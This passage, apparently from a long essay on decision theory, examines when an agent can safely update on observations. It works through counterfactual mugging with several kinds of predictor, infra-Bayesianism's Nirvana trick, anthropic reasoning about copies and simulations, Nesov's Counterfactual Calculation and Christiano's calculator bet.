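| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The critic correctly ranks "always rainbows" above "always puppies" but compares only these two policies, which both ignore the observation. The best of the four policies follows the observation and has a value of 95, the sum of the best term for puppy-world (45) and the best term for rainbow-world (50), as the separation result implies. The prior still determines what counts as evidence for what, so an agent with a bad prior may react badly to what it observes.

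### Information that the agent can drop

Some observations make no difference to the best act, as when the gambler sees the colour of the dealer's tie. Control theorists have a theorem about such cases, called the principle of irrelevant information, and usually credit it to a 1964 paper by the statistician David Blackwell.

In Mahajan's statement of the result, the agent observes two things, s and y, but not the state of the world, w. Its payoff depends on s, w and its act. Suppose that y carries no further information about w once the agent knows s, so that P(w | s, y) = P(w | s). Then some policy that uses s alone does at least as well as any policy that uses both. With finitely many possibilities, this follows because, given s, each act has the same expected payoff whatever y is, so an act that is best for one value of y is best for all of them. Blackwell assumed that a known probability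 distribution generates the observations. He also gave a version of the question in which using the extra information sometimes helps.

When an agent makes a series of decisions, the information it drops must be irrelevant to later states as well as to payoffs. Mahajan (2025), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, gives two conditions under which an agent can replace its full history with a summary without loss. The summary must be enough to calculate the expected reward of each act and to predict the next summary.

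The card game shows why an agent needs both conditions. Suppose the players turn over both cards after the first hand, set them aside, and play a second hand with the two that remain. The old cards affect the second hand's payoffs only through what they reveal about the dealer's new card. A gambler who forgets them can still earn 33 cents on average by following the table. One who remembers them knows which card the dealer holds, challenges only when he will win, and earns 50 cents. *On essential information in sequential decision processes* (2005) gives other sufficient conditions for ignoring parts of the past, with applications such as queue control.

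Evidence can be irrelevant to a predictor without being irrelevant in Blackwell's sense. In the betting example, no predictor responds to the evidence E, but E matters a great deal to the payoff. If the seller asks 0.50 for the slip, an agent that ignores E values the slip at 0.30 and never buys it. Buying only after E is worth 0.24 × 0.50 − 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.05. The agent must therefore use E, even though no predictor responds to it.

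Updating on information that is irrelevant in Blackwell's sense makes no difference. The probabilities conditional on s and y equal those conditional on s alone, so an agent that takes the colour of the tie into account keeps the beliefs it already had.

### Where the separation fails

The derivation breaks down if the payoff in one world depends on what the agent does, or would do, in another. A predictor can create such a link, and so can the agent's own values. To show the second kind of link, Demski altered the puppies and rainbows case so that the hypothesis that puppies are valuable implies that puppies in both universes count, and likewise for rainbows. He calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If the AI always makes puppies, it gets 90 + 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise, for an ex ante value of 90. Always making rainbows is worth 100. Both policies that vary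 with the observation are worth 95.

The best policy is now to make rainbows whatever the AI observes, because in either universe making rainbows adds 50 to the ex ante value and making puppies adds 45. An updating agent that found itself in puppy-world would give the rainbow hypothesis no weight, but what the AI makes there still counts if that hypothesis is true. In the discussion, cousin_it asked when such a hypothesis would make sense. Demski answered that a value system might value the results of computations, and that some computations in one universe are good models of the other. He added that his argument requires only that a broad prior is likely to include these hypotheses, not that they are sensible.

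A policy can also change the chance of an observation, often harmlessly. A driver will see different signs on the coast road than she would inland, but what she does at a junction cannot change the chance that she reached it. So she can plan backwards, working out the best action at each later junction before choosing a road, a method Richard Bellman called dynamic programming.

The derivation no longer applies when what the agent would do on seeing x changes the chance that it sees x, because P(x) is then not the same for every act. In one of cousin_it's examples, bullies avoid people who would hit back, so a disposition to retaliate can benefit someone even when retaliating would do them great harm. Suppose a victim loses 20 from an attack and 10 more by hitting back, and that bullies attack meek people with probability 0.50 and retaliators with probability 0.05. A meek person has an expected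 loss of 0.50 × 20 = 10, and a retaliator has one of 0.05 × 30 = 1.50. Yet a victim who updates on the attack, and expects no further ones, compares a loss of 20 with a loss of 30 and does not hit back. Bullies could select their victims this way without any exotic mechanism, and cousin_it suspected that real bullies respond to some ordinary physical cue.

The last difficulty arises when several copies of an agent make the same observation. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one copy of an agent wakes up (heads) or two copies do (tails), in identical rooms. Each copy can buy a slip for c dollars that pays $1 on tails, and the agent wants to maximize the copies' total winnings. A policy of buying loses c on heads and gains 2 × (1 − c) on tails, so its expected value before the toss is 1 − 1.5c, and buying is worthwhile at any price below about 67 cents. But a copy will pay no more than 50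 cents if it reasons that it was certain to wake up somewhere, keeps its probability for tails at one half, and counts only the effect of its own purchase.

Here a different way of assigning beliefs can fix the problem. A copy might weight each outcome by the expected number of copies in it, which makes tails twice as probable as heads. It will then pay up to 67 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a general result, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) report in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If the agent's policy influences the rest of the world only through exact copies, the best ex ante policy is compatible with causal decision theory combined with beliefs weighted in this way. However, a causal agent with these beliefs may be able to settle on other policies as well. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to many cases in which other parts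 of the world resemble the agent without being exact copies. They also find that if a small change in the agent's policy can make something else's behaviour change abruptly, there are problems in which no reasonable assignment of beliefs about which copy one is will always lead a causal agent to the best ex ante policy.

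## If the predictor does not respond to an observation, is it safe to update on it?

It is not always safe, because "does not respond" can mean several things. Omega may not know whether it is raining but still take into account what the agent would do in the rain. The agent's conduct in the rain then affects its payoff on dry days, so an agent that updates on the rain can lose money. The separation result does not cover such cases.

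### Counterfactual mugging in the rain

A made-up variant of counterfactual mugging shows how this happens. Omega tosses a fair coin on a day that is equally likely to be dry (observation a) or rainy (observation b), independently of the coin. Each of the four combinations of coin and weather therefore has a prior probability of 1/4. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the day is dry and c dollars if it is rainy. On heads, Omega gives the agent up to $10,000, depending on what it predicts the agent would have done on tails. The agent knows these rules and sees the weather before it answers.

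The comparison here is between an updateless agent and one that updates on the weather but not on the coin. When it rains, the updating agent ignores the possibility of a dry day but still gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. Both agents therefore take the prize for heads into account, and any difference between them comes only from updating on the weather.

Suppose that an observant Omega looks at the weather on heads and predicts what the agent would do on tails in the same weather. A policy of paying in the rain adds 1/4 × $10,000 − 1/4 × c to the ex ante value. The updating agent, once it sees rain, calculates 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × c. Both amounts are positive when c is below $10,000, so the updateless and updating agents do the same thing.

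The averaging Omega does not see the weather. It predicts what the agent would do in each kind of weather and sets the prize in proportion to the agent's overall chance of paying: $10,000 if the agent would pay in both, $5,000 if in only one, and nothing if in neither. Being willing to pay in the rain therefore adds $5,000 to the prize on heads, whatever the weather. This raises the ex ante value by 1/2 × $5,000 = $2,500, at an expected cost of c/4, so the best policy is to pay in the rain when c is below $10,000. The updating agent compares 1/2 × $5,000 with 1/2 × c, so it pays only when c is below $5,000. It leaves out the case of heads on a dry day, where being willing to pay in the rain would also have raised the prize.

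At c = $8,000, the updateless agent pays whether or not it rains and has an ex ante value of $5,000 − $25 − $2,000 = $2,975. The updating agent pays only on dry days and has an ex ante value of $2,500 − $25 = $2,475. Updating on the rain costs it $500 on average, although Omega never knew that it was raining.

The all-or-nothing Omega does not see the weather either, and gives the $10,000 only if the agent would pay in both cases. Always paying is worth $5,000 − $25 − c/4, always refusing is worth nothing, and paying in only one kind of weather loses money, so the best policy is to pay in both if c is below $19,900. If the updating agent expects to pay on dry days, the prize depends on its choice in the rain. It therefore compares 1/2 × $10,000 with 1/2 × c and pays in the rain only if c is below $10,000. At c = $15,000, always paying is worth $1,225, while an agent that pays only on dry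 days has an ex ante value of −$25.

Finally, the bare-input Omega predicts by running the agent on an input that describes the coin and the request but leaves out the weather. The agent can answer this input differently than it does when it sees rain or dry weather. Only the answer to the bare input affects the prize, so the best policy, worth $5,000, is to pay on the bare input and refuse in both kinds of weather. The updating agent also refuses in both, because paying would gain it nothing.

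| How Omega sets the prize on heads | The updating agent pays in the rain if | The best policy pays in the rain if |
|---|---|---|
| Observant: predicts the response to the actual weather | c < $10,000 | c < $10,000 |
| Averaging: uses the overall chance of paying | c < $5,000 | c < $10,000 |
| All-or-nothing: requires payment in both kinds of weather | c < $10,000, if it pays on dry days | c < $19,900 |
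| Bare-input: runs the agent without the weather | Never | Never |

The bare-input Omega forecasts correctly for agents that ignore the weather, but it mispredicts an agent that pays in the simulation and refuses in reality. If an agent had to give the same answer to all three inputs, it could only choose between always paying and always refusing, and paying would again be better up to $19,900. The verdict for the bare-input Omega therefore assumes that the agent can give different answers to different inputs.

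### What must the predictor be independent of?

Three of these Omegas would give the same prize whether or not it was raining, but updating on the rain is safe with only one of them, the bare-input Omega. Updating is also safe with the observant Omega, whose prize can change with the weather. So checking whether the weather influences the predictor doesn't show whether updating is safe.

The safety of updating on rain depends on whether the agent's conduct in the rain affects its payoff on dry days. It has no such effect with the observant Omega, which rewards willingness to pay in the rain only when it rains. The averaging and all-or-nothing Omegas cannot tell rainy days from dry ones, so they set a single prize for both, and the agent's conduct in the rain affects that prize. Updating therefore leaves the agent worse off in these two cases.

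We can call an observation "queried" if the predictor works out what the agent would do after making it. Rain is queried for every Omega except the bare-input one. If an observation is not queried, the predictor gives the agent no reason to avoid updating on it, though other things might, such as the nosy values in Demski's puppies and rainbows case. If it is queried, updating may or may not be safe. "The predictor does not depend on the rain" is therefore a good reason to update only if it means that rain is not queried, because a predictor that cannot see the rain may still work out what the agent would do after seeing it.

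### A test for safe updating

The ex ante value of a policy π has two parts, one from the worlds in which the agent observes x and one from all the others:

ex ante value of π = P(x) × E(U | x, π) + R(π)

where R(π) is the expected utility from the branches in which the agent does not observe x, each weighted by its prior probability. An agent that updates on x maximises E(U | x, π) and ignores the rest. It loses nothing if P(x) and R(π) stay the same whatever it does after observing x. Updating on an observation is therefore safe if neither its probability nor the value of any other branch varies with what the agent does there.

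Rain passes this test with the observant Omega. It fails with the averaging Omega, because paying in the rain raises R by 1/4 × $5,000 = $1,250, the expected gain from heads on a dry day. In the original counterfactual mugging, tails has a fixed probability, but the agent's response to tails changes the value of the heads branch. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent's response changes the probability of being in the city, because an agent that would pay in the city is more likely to get there.

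Updating on an observation can be harmless even if the observation fails the test. For example, if paying in the rain costs $3,000, both agents pay the averaging Omega. Failing the test means only that the agent cannot rely on the updated calculation and should also consider the other branches.

Passing the test can also mislead if it depends on a bad choice elsewhere. Suppose an agent facing the all-or-nothing Omega refuses on dry days. It will then get no prize whatever it does in the rain, so rain passes the test, and updating tells the agent to refuse. The same reasoning supports refusing on dry days if the agent refuses in the rain. Each refusal is right given the other, yet at c = $100 an agent that always refuses gives up $4,950. Before relying on the test, the agent should therefore check that rain passes regardless of what the agent does on dry days.

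A commenter on a later post by Nesov, about an unreliable calculator, proposed a similar test: an agent may update on x if doing so gives the same answer as an updateless analysis that does not hold x fixed. This test never permits a wrong update, but it saves no effort, because the agent must finish the updateless analysis to apply it. The commenter also gave a more useful condition, that the decision should have no consequences in any case where x is false. This condition explains why an agent should not update on rain with the averaging Omega. Whether it covers the hitchhiker depends on whether being left in the desert counts as a consequence of what the agent would have done in the city.

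The commenter was more worried about the opposite mistake, taking an observation as given but leaving it out of the probabilities. Suppose an urn contains either 90% red and 10% blue balls or the reverse, with equal probability. Someone draws a red ball and puts it back. A bet on the next draw gains 1 if the colour is the same and loses 2 if it is different. A bettor who knows the first ball was red, but still gives each mix a probability of one half, values the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. After updating, the chance of another red ball is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the bet is worth 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46.

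A full updateless analysis also gives 0.46, since it includes the cases in which the first ball is blue and the bet is on blue. Another participant replied that failing to update never causes errors, but treating something as fixed when it isn't can. The two positions are compatible, because an agent doesn't need to update on rain if it also considers what it would do on dry days. If it considers only rainy days, it needs to use probabilities conditional on rain.

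The same participant pointed out that analysing a thought experiment requires limiting it to some set of possibilities, because otherwise every problem would include every other problem. The commenter agreed, but thought the agent should update normally on whatever the problem statement holds fixed. So in practice even an updateless analysis treats some facts as given, and the test applies to these too.

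### Keeping track of the other branches

An agent can also update on an observation that fails the test if it keeps a record of what the other branches are worth. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, includes a method for this. The framework is mainly meant for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

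In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa use a coin to show why such an agent needs the record. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, on tails it gets 0.5 whatever it says, and on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". Saying "tails" on tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so we can assume the agent will do that. It must still decide what to say on heads.

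| Answer on heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent therefore prefers to say "tails". If it then sees heads and drops the tails branch, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a preference. To avoid this, it keeps the prior weight of one half on the heads branch and adds what it expected to earn on tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These sums match the numbers in the table, so the agent again says "tails".

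The formal version replaces each probability distribution with a pair (m, b). The first item, m, is a probability distribution multiplied by a constant, so its weights need not add up to one. The second, b, is a number that is zero or more. For a function f that gives the utility of each outcome, the agent calculates

value of f = lowest value of m(f) + b among the pairs in the set

where m(f) is the sum of the utilities weighted by m. When the agent updates on x, it removes from m the weight on outcomes that x rules out, and adds to b the expected utility of those outcomes. It then rescales all the pairs in the same way, which does not change its preferences. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP that the constant b keeps track of expected utility in counterfactual scenarios, while the multiplier keeps track of the prior probability of the branch the agent is in.

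With a single probability distribution and no predictor, b is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent can ignore b. It matters in the coin example because it differs between the two environments, and with the averaging Omega because it differs between acts. Suppose again that paying in the rain costs $8,000 and that the agent pays on dry days.

| Act in the rain | Contribution of rainy days | Contribution of dry days (b) | Total |
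|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $500 | $2,475 | $2,975 |
| Refuse | $1,250 | $1,225 | $2,475 |

If the agent looks only at rainy days, it refuses. If it adds b, it pays, as the best policy requires.

This calculation needs a different b for each act, but the environments in infra-Bayesianism respond only to what the agent does, not to what it would do. Diffractor and Vanessa get around this with what they call the Nirvana trick. They replace the predictor with a set of environments, one for each prediction it might have made. If the agent ever acts against the prediction in its environment, it receives infinite utility. A false prediction can then never be the worst case, so an agent that plans for the worst case acts as if the prediction will be correct. It evaluates each act, paying or refusing, with the b that goes with a prediction of that act.

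Kosoy said she first introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found that they could represent a false prediction as an impossible event by giving it an empty set of probability distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the infinite reward follows from the mathematics.

The trick works only if the agent has a chance to prove a false prediction wrong. Kosoy calls the required condition pseudocausality. It means that what happens must not depend on the agent's choices in a situation that has probability zero. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem violates this condition if the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the million. A predictor who wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes leaves box B empty, so the agent never sees the million and can't show that it would have taken only one box. The trick works if the prediction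 is instead about what the agent does on seeing an empty box.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies infra-Bayesianism to several versions of Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. It also states a theorem relating optimal behaviour in the framework to optimal behaviour in the original problem under pseudocausality. Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend it over their own introduction.

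The rain case with the averaging Omega meets this condition, because the coin lands tails on a rainy day with probability 1/4, and the agent can then show whether it pays. The bare-input Omega violates the condition, because the agent always sees the weather outside the simulation and so can never disprove a prediction that it would refuse on the bare input. That false prediction remains the worst case, so the agent sees no advantage in paying on the bare input, although paying there is worth $5,000.

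A small chance of disproving the prediction can also cause trouble if the reward for doing so is finite. In a forum reply, one of the framework's developers worked through a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which the driver is right 99% of the time. The agent gets 0.5 for reaching the city and keeping its money, 0.4 for reaching it and paying, and 0 for dying. Paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A reward of 100 for disproving the prediction leaves these worst-case values unchanged. With a reward of 1, the value of paying falls to 0.01, because a payer whom the driver has misjudged reaches the city only 1% of the time. The agent still pays, but the margin is so small that a slightly different problem could make it choose wrongly.

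The developer added that the difficulty comes from translating the problem into environments that respond only to acts. If the agent instead uses a description of each policy's probable outcomes, it can update on being alive, add the value of the ruled-out branches, and still pay. But it must know how likely it was to be rescued under each policy. With the averaging Omega, it must also know how its conduct in the rain affects the prize on dry days. The off-branch term preserves this information through the update, but the agent cannot learn from it what the predictor responds to.

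### Could the agent be the simulation?

The other approach changes what the agent thinks it has learned. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, then an agent asked for money may be the real agent after the coin lands tails, or a simulation Omega is running after it lands heads. Suppose it assigns each possibility probability one half. If it is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000, and if it is real, paying costs $100. Even a causal agent that updates on everything it sees should then pay, provided the simulation cares about the real agent's money.

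Cooper and colleagues apply the same idea to Newcomb's problem. For a causal agent that assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation, taking only box B is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both boxes. They treat a predictor who is right 75% of the time as one who tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. The agent then makes two choices if it is simulated and one if it is not. If it weights each position by how often it expects that position to occur, as in the case of the identical rooms, it assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation and still takes only box B.

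This approach can correct the mistake about the rain. The averaging Omega could pick the weather for a single simulation at random and award the full $10,000 if the simulated agent pays, which leaves the expected prize unchanged. An agent that sees rain then cannot conclude that it is raining outside, because it may be in a simulation run on a dry day. It is equally likely to be real or simulated, so it pays whenever c is below $10,000, as the best policy requires.

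The all-or-nothing Omega would have to run two simulations on heads, one for each kind of weather. A simulation in the rain therefore occurs with probability 1/2, and a real request in the rain with probability 1/4, so an agent that sees rain assigns probability 2/3 to being simulated. If it expects to pay on dry days, it pays in the rain when 2/3 × $10,000 exceeds 1/3 × c, that is, when c is below $20,000. Under the best policy, it would pay only up to $19,900. If the agent expects to refuse on dry days, it also refuses in the rain, however small c is.

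The agent can therefore follow the best policy but can also settle on a worse one, as was true of exact copies. Cooper and colleagues work out more generally which policies are possible. They use "dependant" for any part of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a simulation, a twin or a prediction. If this dependence is smooth, a causal agent with suitable beliefs about which dependant it might be will stick to a policy exactly when no small shift towards any single act would raise the policy's ex ante value.

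A forum commenter gave an example of a bad policy that an agent might stick to. A driver passes two junctions that look identical and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so he should keep driving. But if he expects to leave at every junction, he concludes that he is at the first. He also expects that if he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1.

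Cooper and colleagues show that the agent can even stick to the worst policy. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. A drug makes Theodora forget, and she decides twice, counting as cooperative only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can explain this dependence by supposing that Theodora simulates her three times on each occasion, copies the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. She then assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. A causal agent with these beliefs may settle on p = 0, p ≈ 0.36 or p ≈ 0.88. Of all policies, p ≈ 0.88 has the highest ex ante value and p ≈ 0.36 the lowest.

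The beliefs in these examples depend on the agent being unable to tell whether it is simulated. A side observation can remove this uncertainty. The bare-input Omega never gives its simulation any weather, so an agent that sees rain or a dry sky knows that it is real and that paying will only cost it money. Updating on the weather does no harm here, because the best policy is to refuse to pay in either weather. An agent that receives the bare input can tell that it is the simulation, and it pays.

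The same inference does harm if the agent's answers are not independent. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. Suppose one has red shoes, the other has blue, and they reason in exactly the same way. The colour plays no part in how either twin decides, but each knows from her own shoes that she is not the other twin. If they then reason causally, both defect, although both would do better if both cooperated.

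To avoid this result, Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to give some probability to being a dependant that does not share its observations. The twin in red shoes can then give some probability to being the twin in blue. They also extend their theorem to agents with several possible observations by considering each observation separately and holding the policy for the others fixed. In this version, if the agent can choose its answers in the rain and on the bare input independently, the bare-input simulation does not influence what it does in the rain. If whatever makes it refuse in the rain would also make it refuse on the bare input, the simulation does affect its decision, and it may have reason to pay.

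Cooper and colleagues calculate the probabilities in these beliefs from how the rest of the world depends on the agent's policy, not only from what the agent sees. By contrast, an ordinary update would rule out being a simulation without weather when the agent sees rain, and being the twin in blue when it sees red shoes. Cooper and colleagues take the world's dependence on the policy as given. To use their method on a side observation, an agent must therefore already know whether the predictor's behaviour depends on how the agent responds to that observation.

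## What if the evidence is about a fact that is the same in every branch?

Updating on evidence about arithmetic can go wrong, even though arithmetic is the same in every branch. If a number is even, it is even whether or not it rains and however Omega's coin lands, so an agent with good evidence that it is even might expect to rely on that evidence in every branch and update on it safely. Two problems about an unreliable calculator show how this can fail, and one of them involves no predictor.

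### Counterfactual Calculation

Nesov posed the first problem in 2011 and called it Counterfactual Calculation. A test asks whether Q, a formula too complicated for the agent to work out, is an even number. The agent initially has no reason to favor even over odd. It types the formula into an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and otherwise errs at random. The display shows "even", so the agent becomes 99% sure that Q is even and writes "even" on the test sheet.

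Omega then appears and asks about the counterfactual in which the agent typed in the same formula on the same occasion but the calculator showed "odd". In that counterfactual, Omega will fill in the test sheet as the agent instructs, whatever the agent's counterpart would have written. The agent must decide whether to tell Omega to write "even".

Before the agent uses the calculator, there are four possibilities.

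| Parity of Q | Display | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even | "Even" | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |
| Even | "Odd" | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Odd | "Even" | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Odd | "Odd" | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

Suppose a correct sheet is worth 1 and a wrong sheet is worth 0, and the instruction applies in every possible world where the display shows "odd". Telling Omega to write "odd" adds 0.495 to the ex ante value, while telling it to write "even" adds 0.005. So an updateless agent that sees "even" writes "even" on its own sheet and tells Omega to write "odd" on the other sheet.

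Now suppose that Omega takes the agent's own world and changes only the display. Omega then produces the "odd" on the display, so it carries no information about Q. Omega alters one sheet for each world in which the agent really saw "even", and Q keeps the parity it has in that world. The relevant rows are now the two in which the calculator showed "even", so telling Omega to write "even" adds 0.495 and telling it to write "odd" adds 0.005.

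Nesov meant the instruction to apply in every world where the display shows "odd". He explained in the comments that a counterfactual is an event that many possible worlds can fit, and he revised the post to make this clear.

One commenter also arrived at "odd", by assuming that the agent and its counterpart reason alike, with "even" and "odd" swapped. If Omega makes the same offer whichever answer the display shows, each of them dictates the answer on the other's sheet. If both name the answer on their own display, every sheet contradicts the display in its own branch and 99% of the sheets are wrong, whereas if both name the opposite answer, 99% are right.

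### The case for "even"

Other commenters thought the answer was obviously "even". They reasoned that Q is very probably even and the formula is the same in the counterfactual, so the calculator there has very probably made a mistake, which the agent can correct. One of them imagined that Fermi and von Neumann had worked out the parity long ago and locked the answer in a safe, where it would be the same whatever the calculator displayed.

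This argument is right that Q cannot be even in one branch and odd in another. But the parity of Q also determines how many worlds the instruction applies in. If Q is even, the calculator shows "odd" in only 1% of worlds, and if Q is odd, it does so in 99% of them. Another commenter noted that the instruction "even" therefore has a 99% chance of helping in 1% of worlds and a 1% chance of doing harm in 99% of them. The expected gain and loss are equal, since 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99, so an agent that first updates on its own display and then weighs the worlds where its instruction applies is indifferent. This commenter chose "odd" only out of risk aversion.

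Several readers thought the problem lacked necessary information. One wanted to know where the counterfactual departs from the actual world, and would say "even" if Omega changes only the display but "odd" if Omega repairs a fault inside the calculator. Another wanted to know how Omega chose which counterfactual to ask about. If Omega was always going to contradict the agent's display, the question is no evidence about Q, and the agent should stay 99% sure that Q is even. If Omega was instead reporting the result of its own calculator, the agent would have two equally reliable readings that disagree, and each parity would have probability one half.

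A causal argument also gives one half. Q causes what the display shows, so setting the display by hand breaks the connection between them. The commenter who made this argument concluded that the agent would then know nothing about Q in the counterfactual. This does not follow if Q has the same parity there as in the actual world, because the agent still has its own reading as evidence.

McAllister, who had written the formal account of UDT with stored mappings, tried to express the problem in that formalism and found that it involves two kinds of probability. The 99% is a weight on worlds, because the calculator works in some worlds and fails in others. The one half measures the agent's uncertainty about mathematics, because Q has the same parity in every world. "Odd" is still the better instruction in these terms. If Q is odd, it produces a correct sheet in the 99% of worlds where the calculator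 works, and if Q is even, it produces a wrong sheet in the 1% where the calculator fails. Nesov objected that the programs in McAllister's formalism are a poor model of possible worlds, since a single program could run all the others. His objection doesn't affect this comparison, which uses only the numbers in the table.

### Observation and proof

Nesov wanted to contrast logical knowledge, which comes from working something out, with observational knowledge, which comes from looking at something such as a display. If someone has proved that 2 + 2 = 4, the result seems to hold even in a counterfactual where a calculator shows 3. An agent that sees "even" on the display can rely on that reading to fill in its own sheet, but apparently not to decide what belongs on the sheet in a counterfactual where the display shows "odd". Nesov asked why. He noted that in an updateless analysis, such a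 reading counts as knowledge only in the sense that the agent should bet a certain way. He thought this left out the strong impression of having learned the answer.

The table partly explains this. A reading of "even" is evidence that Q is even because calculators show "even" more often when it is. For the same reason, Q is more likely to be odd in worlds where the calculator shows "odd". If the agent plans for all those worlds from the prior, the best guide to the answer in each world is the reading there.

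An infallible proof would work differently because nobody can correctly prove that Q is even if it is odd. If Q were odd, Omega could not find out what the agent would say after such a proof. The instruction would therefore matter only if Q is even, so the agent should tell Omega to write "even".

But real proofs can contain mistakes, and a variant in the comments shows why this matters. The agent uses a method that errs once in a trillion uses, and the result is "even". In the counterfactual, it has only an old calculator that errs once in ten uses, and the display shows "odd". If the instruction applies in all worlds with that display, "odd" is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "even" is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The agent should therefore trust the old calculator over its own much better method. By the same argument, it should trust the calculator over its own proof if there is any chance that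 the proof is wrong.

This looks less strange given what Omega has to do. If Q is odd, the better method almost never gives "even", but Omega still works out what the agent would say after that rare error and applies the answer in every world where the old calculator shows "odd". The instruction therefore has as much influence as one the agent would often give. If Omega instead waited for an agent to give the instruction and then filled in a single sheet for the same Q, "even" would be right all but once in a trillion times.

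Some commenters doubted that the two kinds of knowledge differ. One pointed out that someone who checks 2 + 2 by pairing off imagined dots, or reads a proof line by line, relies on a brain, which is also an imperfect calculator. Another replaced Q with a coin in a sealed box and the calculator with a scanner that is usually right. A reply argued that the two problems don't differ in any relevant way, because the box could contain the formula and the scanner could include a person who types it into a calculator. On this view, it matters whether the agent's method could have given the wrong answer, and the subject need not be mathematical. A further question is how much mathematics the prior should already contain, which becomes more pressing when Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact.

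### A bet with no predictor

In 2021, Paul Christiano described a similar mistake that needs no predictor, let alone one with Omega's unusual powers. An agent gives probability one half to a mathematical statement X, such as that 139,926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314,159, which means that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. A calculator that is right 99% of the time indicates that X is true. Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. At 99% confidence, the agent should risk at most $99 to win $1, so it should refuse.

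Christiano shows that an evidential agent may accept. He assumes that the universe is large enough to contain many copies of the agent, say N, that use equally unreliable calculators and face the same decision. The agent cares about the total money all the copies win. It also treats its own choice as evidence that every copy with the same display will choose the same way.

If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and by betting they win $0.99N between them. If X is false, only 0.01N copies see "true", and by betting they lose 0.01N × $1,000 = $10N. After updating on its display, the agent gives X a probability of 99% and calculates

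0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ $0.88N

so it accepts. An agent that chooses by the prior calculates

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N

and refuses. To win $1, the updating agent would risk up to (0.99 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.01) = $9,801. With the prior, the limit is (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.01) = $99. The updating agent therefore bets as if it were about 99.99% sure of X.

If the copies consider a thousand such statements, half of them true, and accept the bet whenever the display shows "true", they win $495N on the true statements and lose $5,000N on the false ones. Across all copies and statements, the display shows "true" 500N times and is correct 495N times, so 99% of these readings are correct. The updating agent treats this 99% as the chance that it is in a world where X is true and then multiplies by the number of copies in that world, which counts the same evidence twice.

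Christiano thinks the agent should keep the sum over copies and drop the update. An evidential agent that cares about all the copies and expects them to choose alike cannot ignore how many there are. He says the usual arguments for updating are really about how an agent should bet. In his view, an updated probability describes the odds at which a good evidential calculation leads the agent to bet, and should not be an input to that calculation.

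According to one commenter, a learning algorithm could make the same mistake without this reasoning. Suppose many identical copies of an algorithm learn from rewards based on everyone's total winnings, and each round the bet is offered either to the copies that saw "true" or to those that saw "false". Many copies learn to take the bet when it wins, but only a few learn to avoid it when it loses, so they can end up taking bets that lose money on average.

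### What can go wrong when nobody responds to the evidence?

Both agents go wrong by updating on a reading and then weighing the consequences by how many worlds or copies have a particular reading.

| Problem | Where the agent's choice takes effect | Odds using the prior | Odds after updating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Calculation | Worlds where the display shows "odd" | 99 to 1 for "odd" | 1 to 1 |
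| Calculator bet | Copies whose display shows "true" | 99 to 1 for X | 9,801 to 1 for X |

In Counterfactual Calculation, the first use of the evidence favours "even" and the second favours "odd", so they cancel out. In the bet, both uses favour X.

Omega does not respond to the parity of Q, but it works out what the agent would say on seeing "even" and uses that answer in branches where the display shows "odd". The reading fails the general test for safe updating because the agent's response to it changes the value of other branches. Updating can be unsafe even without a predictor. In Christiano's bet, nobody predicts what the agent would do, and the bookmaker's terms do not depend on it. An agent that counts other agents' choices along with its own must also check whether the number of those agents depends on the fact that its evidence is about.

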